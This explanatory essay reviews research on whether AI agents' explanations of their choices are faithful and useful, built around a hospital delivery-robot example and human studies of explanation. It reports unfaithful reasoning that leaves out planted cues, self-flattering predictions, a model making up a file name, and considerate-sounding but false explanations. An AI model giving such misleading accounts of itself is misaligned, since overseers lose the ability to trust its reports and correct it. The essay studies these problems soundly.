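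A teacher who sees only the final answer may miss even more. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the cue, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised. But the models were asked to select an answer, not to explain it, so they could leave the cue out of a short answer without hiding anything.

Planted cues are artificial, but reasoning can be unfaithful without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

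Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has also been cautious. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's 2025 statement that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether reasoning was faithful. In its 2026 documentation for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for things the model had not written down, such as a suspicion that someone was testing it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic presented most of those findings with caveats about how far to trust the tools.

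### Naming the attribute that decided a choice

An agent that explains why it chose one objective over another has to identify the consideration that decided the choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked four families of models for almost exactly this kind of explanation. The models chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on all four, and after each choice the model named the attribute that had mattered most.

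The researchers used 400 problems to estimate how strongly each attribute affected a model's choices. On 100 new problems, those estimates predicted the choice 80.4% of the time, so the models chose fairly systematically. But the attribute a model named matched the one with the strongest estimated effect only 61.0% of the time.

If the ratings were spread evenly, a model could match the strongest attribute roughly half the time by naming, at random, one of the attributes on which its chosen option was better. Compared with that baseline, 61% is a modest improvement. However, some mismatches were close calls between two attributes. Freedman and Toni found 42.0% disagreement where the two strongest attributes had similar effects, but only 11.0% where one was clearly ahead.

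They then tested the models' reasons directly. In 314 cases where the named attribute differed from the estimated one, they removed each in turn and asked the model to choose again. Removing the named attribute changed the choice 36.0% of the time, while removing the estimated one changed it 59.2% of the time. In these cases, a teacher who wanted to change the model's choice would have done better to rely on its past choices than on its stated reason.

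### Self-knowledge or a good guess

The two sides in this debate disagree about whether a model's report carries information about the model's own decision process or is a guess that any observer could make from general knowledge of how AI systems behave. An accurate report doesn't settle the question, because a guess can also be accurate.

The way to separate the two is to compare the model with an outsider that has the same evidence. For the delivery robot, the comparison would work like this:

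1. Record a set of the robot's choices between routes.
2. Ask the robot's model to predict what it would do in new situations, or to explain choices in a way that helps someone else predict them.
3. Give another model the same record and the same task.
4. Put the robot in the new situations and see which model's answers were more useful.

If the robot's model does better, it may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider cannot get from its behaviour. A more capable outsider could predict better just because it reasons better, so researchers should also have each model predict the other. If the two do equally well, the robot's report may still be true, but the teacher could have got the same information from the outsider.

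#### Evidence for self-knowledge

Mayne and colleagues found that a model's explanations of its own answers make its behaviour slightly easier to predict. They asked 18 models to make predictions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other models then tried to predict what each of the 18 would say about a similar case, with and without its explanation. The explanations reduced the predictors' errors by 11% to 37%.

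The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The original explanations consistently reduced errors by more than the replacements did, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the model family, but the replacements still gave 88% to 95% of the benefit. The replacements came from models that were explaining their own answers and had not studied the first model's record. An unrelated model that had studied that record might have produced explanations as useful as the originals.

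Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry straight on, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

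Training can produce stronger evidence of self-knowledge. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to answer whether removing a cue would change their response. The correct answers in the training data described an earlier version of each model, and the models' behaviour shifted slightly during training. Where the two versions behaved differently, the explanations matched the current behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on three tasks, whereas a model that merely imitated its training data would have kept describing the earlier version. The explanations tracked current behaviour only if the training also kept that behaviour close to the original.

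*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also found that trained models explained themselves better than other models could explain them, even when the other models were more capable.

#### Evidence for guessing

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, obtained much less favourable results. They measured how often models behaved in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and asked the models to predict these rates for different situations. The average correlation between the models' predictions and their actual behaviour was 0.04 when they had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions.

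The outside predictions were at least as accurate. Asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave a correlation of 0.28, and averaging what other models predicted about themselves gave 0.35. When a model and an outside analyst both read the model's past results, the analyst's predictions were better (0.28 compared with 0.19). Newer and larger models were better at predicting how AI systems behave in general, but not at identifying how their own behaviour differed.

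The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was to make their answers more flattering. They estimated rates of harmful behaviours about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A robot might likewise underestimate how often it disturbs people.

Two of the nine tests measured whether agents that use tools follow policy. Models differed greatly on these tests, so there was more for self-knowledge to explain. Their predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at 0.11 and 0.22. This was better than their predictions about agents in general, at −0.09 and 0.02, but no better overall than predictions from other models' answers, at 0.24 and 0.21. The models saw only the start of each task, so the correlations may be low partly because a long series of actions is hard to forecast.

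Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and trained each to make the same predictions about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the training improved the predictions but gave no sign of privileged access.

#### Weighing the two sides

These results conflict less than they seem to. Mayne and colleagues asked for explanations of choices that a model had just made, while Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked for forecasts of its behaviour. The studies also gave outsiders different evidence, and only some of the models had special training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

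The evidence favours treating an ordinary model's report of its reasons as a guess, well informed by general knowledge of how agents behave. The guess is most likely to be right when the agent behaves as most agents would, but teachers usually ask "why?" when the agent has surprised them.

Tools that read a model's internal activity do not yet solve this problem. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three of them helped one model predict how changes to a prompt would affect another model's behaviour. None improved its predictions. The tools often detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they rarely showed that the feature had caused the behaviour.

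### What a teacher can do now

A teacher can test a stated reason by changing the factor it cites and seeing whether the choice changes. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that automates this test. In one case, a model claimed that a short program for producing random numbers returned values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The program called its two inputs "max" and "min", and the model made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30, which showed that the misleading names had caused the error.

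In another case, which involved a tool and two conflicting objectives, a model made up a file name instead of reporting that the file was missing. Its instructions told it to respond with "NO other text", and when the system removed that rule, the model reported the problem. The teacher should rewrite such a rule because it did not allow the model to report a missing file.

An investigation of this kind typically involves between 5 and 15 changes to the prompt and costs about one or two dollars with an expensive model. The delivery robot's teacher could do a smaller version by hand:

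1. **Save everything the model saw**, including its instructions, the map and the sensor readings, along with any reasoning it wrote.
2. **Repeat the original decision**, perhaps 30 times, in a simulation where the tools don't move the robot. A language model may choose differently each time, so a single repeat proves little.
3. **Change only the stated reason.** If the robot cited the two people in the short corridor, remove them and repeat the decision another 30 times.
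4. **Try reasons it didn't mention**, such as a remark by the teacher or a mark on the map.

If the robot takes the long route in 27 of 30 runs with the people there and 4 of 30 without them, their presence affected its choice. If it still takes the long route in 27 of 30 runs without them, the teacher should try removing other possible reasons along with the people before rejecting the stated one.

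The teacher can test whether the robot acts as if it had a weight, even though there is no stored weight to remove. If the robot counts disturbing one person as three extra minutes, it should switch to the short route once the long one takes more than 12 minutes. If it switches at 9 minutes, it is counting each person as only one and a half minutes.

The teacher can also give another model the same record and ask it for the robot's reason. If both models cite the people in the corridor, their agreement is weak evidence, because both may be making the same obvious guess. If they disagree, the teacher has two explanations to test.

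For trade-offs that come up often, the teacher can have a small program compare the options instead of relying on the model's account. The model could pass the program the minutes and the number of people for each route, and the program would apply a stored weight and return the better route. The record would then contain the totals that decided the choice. The teacher would still need to check the inputs, because the model would decide which routes to submit and report how many people were in the corridor.

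## Judging an explanation by what the teacher learns

By clearing the short corridor and repeating the decision, a teacher can check whether the people there really were the robot's reason for taking the long route. But a true reason can still leave the teacher unable to predict the robot or correct it. Researchers judge explanations in at least seven ways:

| Measure | How to find out |
|---|---|
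| Faithfulness | Change the cited reason and see whether the behaviour changes |
| Length | Count the words or the reasons |
| Liking | Ask people which explanation they prefer |
| Felt understanding | Ask people how well they think they understand the agent |
| Trust | Ask people how far they would rely on the agent |
| Prediction | Ask people what the agent will do in a new case, and check |
| Correction | Let people correct the agent, and check whether it then does what they want |

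Researchers can easily measure liking, trust and the feeling of understanding with a questionnaire. To find out what the teacher has learned, they have to measure how well the teacher can predict the agent's behaviour or correct it.

### How the measures come apart

Suppose the teacher thinks that disturbing one person is only as bad as taking one more minute. By that standard, the short route counts as 8 minutes and the robot should have taken it. The teacher asks why it went the long way. The next day, building work stretches the long route to 13 minutes, and there are again two people in the short corridor. The robot counts the short route as 12 minutes, so this time it takes the short one. Here are four answers it might have given the day before:

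| Answer | Is it true? | What the teacher expects the next day | How the teacher would correct the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I care about the people who work here." | Yes, but it is vague | Long route (wrong) | Lower the weight, without knowing how far |
| "I never disturb anyone if there is another way round." | No | Long route (wrong) | Look for a strict rule that does not exist |
| A 40-page printout of everything the robot stored | Yes | Short route, if they find the weight | Lower the weight to below 2, if they find it |
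| "I count disturbing one person as three extra minutes, and there were two people in the short corridor." | Yes | Short route (right) | Lower the weight from 3 to below 2 |

The teacher might like the first answer best because it is short and pleasant. They might feel they understand the robot best after the second because it gives a simple rule. They might trust the printout most just because it is thorough. Only experiments can show how people react, and in those described below, people's reactions were often a poor guide to what they had learned.

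### Two tests for one explanation

A fuller answer from the robot would cover both of the teacher's original questions:

> I had 60 units of battery and the two jobs together needed 75, so I did only the one I value more. I took the long route because there were two people in the short corridor, and I count disturbing one person as being as bad as taking three extra minutes.

A replanning test changes one cited factor at a time and has the robot plan again. If the answer is true, the plan should change as follows:

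| Cited factor | Change | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| 60 units of battery | Raise to 75 | Does both jobs |
| Delivery valued at 0.8, mopping at 0.6 | Lower delivery to 0.5 | Mops instead of delivering |
| Weight of 3 per person | Lower to 1 | Takes the short route (8 against 10) |
| Two people in the short corridor | Remove one | Takes the short route (9 against 10) |

The changes have to be large enough to show an effect. With 70 units of battery, the robot would still do only one job, so a tester who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the battery had not mattered. Checking what stays the same is also useful. For example, the extra battery should not affect the route, because the answer gives a different reason for the detour. If the robot switches to the short route when it has 75 units, the answer is incomplete.

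A prediction test measures what the teacher has learned. Two groups of people see what the robot did, but only one hears its explanation. Both then predict what it will do in new cases. The score is the difference in accuracy between the groups, because people can guess many cases without any explanation. For example, almost anyone would expect the robot to avoid the short corridor if there were five people in it. A better test case has three people in the corridor and a long route of 16 minutes. The short route then counts as 6 + (3 × 3) = 15 minutes, so the robot takes it. People who have heard the weight can work this out, while those who have only seen yesterday's detour would probably expect another one.

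The two tests catch different failures. The 40-page printout would pass the replanning test, but few teachers could use it to predict anything. The false rule about never disturbing anyone would pass a prediction test in which every detour was short. New cases can also expose mistakes that an explanation did not address, such as the false beliefs that remain when model reconciliation corrects only what one plan requires.

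### Trust and preference in Winikoff's experiment

Winikoff tested whether contrastive explanations work better than full ones by asking people about their liking, trust and sense of understanding. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations of what the system did, another received contrastive ones, and a third received none.

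Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 people who responded, excluding 12 who failed both of the survey's attention checks, 18 who failed one, and 27 who answered the short and long questions about trust inconsistently. Excluding people for their answers about trust is a little risky when trust is also a main outcome, because it could affect the groups differently.

The median ratings for trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

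| Explanation | Pancake robot | Search-and-rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 | 3.17 |

(The paper swaps the two medians for full explanations when it compares them with no explanation, but the order of the groups is the same either way.)

People who read contrastive explanations trusted both systems significantly more than people who read full ones. Trust with either type of explanation did not differ significantly from trust with no explanation, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that explanations increased trust. In two scenarios, one with each system, people who read full explanations were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation.

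Near the end of the survey, all participants compared the full and contrastive explanations for all six scenarios. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the rest. In the two scenarios where people preferred the full explanation, those who read it had been less confident than those who read no explanation, but a designer who chose explanations by popularity would still have picked it.

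The evidence that contrastive explanations improve felt understanding is weak. They scored significantly higher in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.041). If the type of explanation made no difference, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant result. Ratings of the explanations' quality and level of detail did not differ significantly in any scenario.

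People's trust in these two systems also correlated with their trust in technology in general, at 0.52 for the pancake robot and 0.38 for the drone. A teacher who trusts the delivery robot may therefore have trusted it before it explained anything.

Participants in the experiment did not have to predict what a system would do next, which may matter because explanations can help with one task and not another. Winikoff cites a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and others, in which contrastive explanations did not improve people's understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but did make them better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared several types of explanation with none and also found that the type matters, reporting benefits from counterfactual explanations and shortcomings in confidence scores.

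### Whether people can identify an agent's goal

A stricter experiment gives people a question with a right answer. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One earned reward for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make vulnerable, and a third for surviving. The fourth lost reward for every moment it stayed alive, so it learned to lose a life quickly.

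The researchers showed 100 people a situation from the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and asked which of the four goals the agent had. Each person answered four questions for each of four types of explanation, and then rated how well they had understood it:

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Felt understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
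| A graph and description of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| A description of its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| An image highlighting what most influenced its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy. The descriptions of the next action felt almost as clear as the videos but led to accuracy little better than guessing. The graphs of expected reward felt the least clear but led to the second-highest accuracy.

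Even that accuracy came mostly from one goal. The agent that was trying to lose a life was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it by a minus sign, and they did so 50.5% of the time. They identified the other three goals correctly about 30% of the time on average.

People's confidence was no better a guide to whether they were right. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about highlighted images, but only 24% of those 188 were correct. For descriptions of the next action, very confident answers were correct 20.8% of the time. Confidence was informative only for the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones (leaving aside five "very unconfident" answers, too few to judge).

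People who saw only the next action chose "survive" too often, giving that answer 144 times when it was right 100 times. Towers and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to believe that an agent is playing sensibly. Even with the videos, more than half of the answers about the agent that was trying to lose a life gave it some other goal. A teacher who assumes that the delivery robot must have had a sensible reason could make the same kind of mistake, and teachers are most likely to need an explanation when that assumption is false.

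The success of the videos counts in favour of explanations drawn from past episodes. But Towers and colleagues did not include a group that only watched the agent play the game. Such a group might have done just as well, in which case the stored episodes would have added nothing. Some participants also said the survey or the explanations confused them, which may have lowered all the scores.

Combining explanations may help more than choosing the best one. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports an experiment with 124 people and a simple strategy game. Highlighted images and bars showing each type of reward significantly improved people's understanding when shown together, but neither did when shown alone. Amitai and colleagues found something similar when they combined such bars with videos.

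### Teaching an agent without seeing what it has learned

A teacher who wants to correct an agent has to know what it has learned. Suppose the delivery robot learns its weight per person from its teacher, and at first knows only that the weight is between 0 and 4. The teacher's own figure is 1.5. On the first day, the teacher guides the robot along the short route, past two people, to save four minutes, and the robot works out that the weight is below 2.

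The teacher cannot see this and repeats the same demonstration every day for a week. The robot learns nothing more, because each demonstration fits every weight below 2. If the robot had said, "I now think that disturbing one person counts as less than two minutes, but I don't know how much less", the teacher could have looked for a more useful case. In another corridor, a detour of four extra minutes might avoid disturbing four people. Taking that detour would show that the weight is above 1, and the robot would have narrowed it to between 1 and 2 in two demonstrations.

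Sanneman and Shah (2021) make this argument in general terms in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*. They consider a person and an agent working towards the same reward, which only the person knows. The person teaches best by choosing the actions that reveal the most about the reward, but to do so they have to track what the agent currently believes. This may be too hard for them, so the agent should explain its current estimate of the reward.

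An agent can explain its objective by describing the quantities it considers and their weights. It can list them all, list only the most important, or combine them into broader ones, such as merging noise, crowding and blocked doorways into "disturbance". Alternatively, it can show how the weights affect its behaviour by demonstrating its best and worst routes, showing what it would do in the situations that matter most, or showing how much of each action's value comes from each type of reward.

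Sanneman and Shah also propose four tests of whether a person has understood the agent's reward:

- The person describes in their own words how the agent decides.
- They pick the quantities it uses from a list that includes some it does not use, and weight them.
- They choose which of several routes the agent would consider best.
- They demonstrate the best route themselves.

For the description and the list, the score is the number of items the teacher gets right divided by the number of different items in the teacher's answer and the true answer combined. Each item is either a quantity or a statement about which quantity counts for more. In choosing a route, the delivery robot considers minutes and people, and one person counts for more than one minute, so the true answer has three items. Suppose the teacher thinks the robot considers people and battery, and that people count for more.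 Only one of the five different items is correct, so the teacher scores 0.2.

This score doesn't measure how large the weights are. A teacher who thinks the robot counts disturbing one person as 500 minutes would get full marks, because they have the right quantities in the right order. But they would make bad predictions about long detours, so the tests that involve choosing routes are essential.

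The score for demonstrating a route has a different problem. If $R(\xi^*)$ is the agent's reward for the best route and $R(\xi^H)$ its reward for the route the person demonstrates, the score is

$$1 - \frac{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^H)}{R(\xi^*)}$$

Suppose a delivery earns the robot 50 points, minus the weighted total for the route. The long route earns 40 and the short route 38, so a teacher who wrongly demonstrates the short one scores 38/40, or 0.95. If the robot earns nothing for the delivery, the rewards are −10 and −12, and the same mistake scores −12/−10, or 1.2, which is higher than the 1 for a perfect answer. The formula therefore works only when rewards are positive, and even then a wrong route can score close to 1. Counting how often the teacher picks the right route would avoid both problems.

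The 2021 paper only proposes an experiment. Sanneman and Shah predicted that describing the weights would work better for simple rewards and showing behaviour would work better for complex ones. They reported their results in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). People found rewards with more quantities harder to understand and more work to think about. But stating the reward directly was effective for both simple and complex rewards, which seems to go against the prediction. Among the other methods, combining quantities into broader ones helped understanding most. For complex rewards, it was also associated with a lower workload, while giving full or nearly full information was associated with a higher one.

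The delivery robot weighs only two quantities when choosing its route, so it should state both weights. A robot with 30 quantities might do better to start with a few broad ones and give the details when the teacher asks.

### Explanations that improve the teacher's corrections

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people correct robots. In its game, three robot scouts look for a safe path across an unknown map while a human commander guides them. The scouts can also save time, explore the map, investigate suspicious devices and collect resources. The game gives the commander a percentage for how much each of these four goals matters, and the scouts must infer the percentages from the commander's feedback.

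In each round, every scout proposes a move, and the commander accepts or rejects it. The scouts then update their estimate of the commander's priorities. They assume that accepted proposals fit those priorities better than rejected ones. They also assume that the commander is trying to teach them, and so has chosen the combination of answers that brings their estimate closest to the truth.

The researchers divided 135 people into three groups of 45. The first group saw only the proposals. The second also got a sentence on each proposal's main benefit, such as saving time. The third got this sentence and a fuller explanation of the proposal's drawbacks and of how the scouts' estimate of the commander's priorities was changing.

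The researchers scored the scouts by comparing each scout's ranking of the four goals with the true ranking. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The scouts scored about 0.2 with commanders who saw only proposals, 0.4 with those who got brief explanations and 0.5 with those who got full ones. Ignoring ties, these scores mean the scouts put about 60%, 70% and 75% of pairs of goals in the right order. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant.

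The scouts planned and learned the same way in all three groups, so the improvement must have come from better feedback. This makes the experiment unusually good evidence that explanations help people teach. It does not show that the scouts performed the task better as a result, a question Yuan and colleagues leave to future work.

They also measured how well people understood the scouts by asking them to estimate the percentages the scouts were currently using. People who saw only proposals were no more accurate at the end of the game than at the start. Those who saw full explanations were the most accurate from halfway through the game onward. Full explanations therefore gave people a better understanding than brief ones, without clearly improving their feedback.

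Yuan and colleagues suggest that the game may have left people too busy to use the extra detail, or that the feedback may have been too crude for it to help, since accepting or rejecting three proposals allows only eight responses. If the delivery robot's teacher can only approve or reject a route, it makes little difference whether they know that the weight is 3 or 3.5. The extra detail becomes useful when they can change the weight themselves.

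Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, even though the scouts' estimates and people's understanding did. The scouts would always reach their destination eventually, which may have given people little reason to distrust them. If the experiment had measured only trust, the explanations would have appeared to make no difference.

#### Telling the teacher what is missing

A robot can also help its teacher by saying what it doesn't yet know. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, studied robots that learn from demonstrations in which the teacher may have neglected something. Suppose the teacher guides the delivery robot along ten routes, some past many people and some past none. The demonstrations look the same whether the teacher doesn't mind disturbing people or was concentrating on speed.

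The researchers' model of teaching shows why. Let $\phi_i(\tau)$ be the amount of quantity $i$ on route $\tau$, $\theta_i$ its weight in the teacher's true reward, and $\beta_i$ the attention that the teacher pays to it. The probability that the teacher demonstrates the route is

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

If the attention $\beta_i$ is zero, the weight $\theta_i$ has no effect on the probability, so the robot cannot learn it from the demonstrations. The robot therefore looks for quantities that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the teacher had controlled them. It then names the most likely one, as in "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations.

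Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm that carried a mug across a table. They knew that the arm should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and avoid a laptop and people. Each person gave more demonstrations under three conditions: after hearing which quantity the arm was unsure about, after watching it move according to what it had learned, and with no guidance. The learned reward improved by about 2% of the possible range when the arm named the quantity, and got slightly worse in the other two conditions. After watching the arm move, people often misidentified what was wrong.

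Most of the improvement depended on how the robot used the new demonstrations. After naming a quantity, the robot assumed that people had concentrated on it, so it learned about that quantity mainly from the new demonstrations and about the rest from the old ones. When the researchers removed this assumption, the reward got worse even with the explanation. When they applied the assumption in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation seems to have helped mainly by giving the robot good reason to make this assumption.

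Participants would not have identified the best method from their own experience. Five preferred hearing the explanation, five preferred watching the arm and two preferred no guidance. They reported about the same workload in each condition. One person who liked watching the arm said it was easier to make a small change to an existing movement. The results are tentative because the study had only 12 participants. The arm also always named the right quantity, so the study does not show what happens when a robot asks about the wrong one.

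#### Contrasting routes for a learned reward

An agent cannot state the weights if its reward was learned by a neural network that contains no list of quantities. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, instead show people pairs of behaviours that start from the same situation, along with the average reward the network gives each one. If the network gave the delivery robot's detour a higher reward than a route past two people, the teacher could guess that the network penalises disturbing people. The teacher would need more pairs to rule out other explanations, such as a preference for wide corridors.

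The method searches for pairs with very different rewards but similar behaviour, starting from situations where the choice matters. It also favours pairs that are short, realistic and different from earlier ones.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated rescue from a burning building, using a neural network in place of a person. The network learned from 800 pairs, using 46 measurements the researchers had designed, such as the average distance from an object. It then predicted the rewards of behaviours it had not seen. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the true rewards, so they accounted for at most 36% of the variation in those rewards.

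This shows that the pairs contain information about the reward, but a teacher may not be able to extract it. Nobody would study 800 pairs, and people can compare only a few features at a time. The best pairs for a person could also differ from the best pairs for the network. Favouring short pairs, for instance, did little or nothing for the network but might help a person a great deal. Wehner and colleagues make this point and call for a study with people. They also tested only one reward function in one environment.

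### Persuasive explanations of bad choices

A persuasive explanation can make a teacher trust a choice that they should have rejected. For example, a robot might say, "I took the long route to avoid disturbing people," when the corridor was empty and its map was out of date. A teacher who is convinced by this considerate-sounding answer will leave the map uncorrected, even though the explanation would score well on a questionnaire about trust.

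Most of the experiments above could not have detected this. The systems in Winikoff's experiment behaved well, so more trust was the right response. The full explanations that lowered people's confidence did harm there, but might have been useful if they had also lowered confidence in a system that was making mistakes. The scouts in Yuan and colleagues' game made no catastrophic mistakes.

The remedy is to include agents that choose badly, and to count an explanation as helpful only if people approve the good choices and reject the bad ones. Sukkerd and colleagues did this by giving the robot the wrong priorities in half of their questions, and Towers and colleagues included an agent that was trying to lose. Designers can create such agents by changing a weight, supplying an old map or training on the wrong reward, and will then know which choices are bad.

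For the delivery robot, a test might use these four cases, in all of which it takes the long route:

| What is going on | What the robot says | What the teacher should do |
|---|---|---|
| Two people are in the short corridor, and the teacher also counts each as three minutes | "I count disturbing one person as three extra minutes." | Change nothing |
| Two people are in the short corridor, but the teacher counts each as one minute | "I count disturbing one person as three extra minutes." | Lower the weight to below 2 |
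| The short corridor is empty, but the map shows it as closed | "My map shows the short corridor as closed." | Correct the map |
| The short corridor is empty, but the map shows it as closed | "I wanted to avoid disturbing people." | Reject the answer and check the robot's beliefs |

An explanation that made teachers approve of everything would lead to the right response only in the first case. One that made them suspicious of everything would fail in that case, because they would change a robot that was already doing what they wanted. In the last case, both the belief behind the behaviour and the explanation are false, so teachers need a way to check the explanation, such as looking at the corridor or running a replanning test.

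The test cases also need to separate good weights from bad ones. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) study how to do this with as few questions as possible, which they call a "driver's test" for agents. They point out that infinitely many reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour, so an agent can have different weights from the teacher's and still be aligned, provided that everything it considers best is also best under the teacher's weights.

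Suppose the teacher considers disturbing one person as bad as 2.5 extra minutes of travel, and every detour in the hospital adds one, two or four minutes for each person it spares. Any weight between 2 and 4 then leads to the same choices as the teacher's. The teacher can test a robot with two questions, about the detours closest to 2.5 minutes on either side. The robot should take a detour that adds two minutes per person spared and refuse one that adds four. The delivery robot, with its weight of 3, would pass.

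Brown and colleagues prove that short tests of this kind can work when the agent always chooses what is best by its own reward and that reward is a weighted sum of quantities the tester also knows. A robot that runs on a language model may not meet either condition, because its choices can vary between runs and may depend on something nobody thought to include.

A pass also applies only to the hospital's current layout. If builders open a new corridor where the detour takes 2.8 extra minutes per person, weights of 2.5 and 3 will lead to different routes. A teacher who has heard the robot's weight can lower it in advance.
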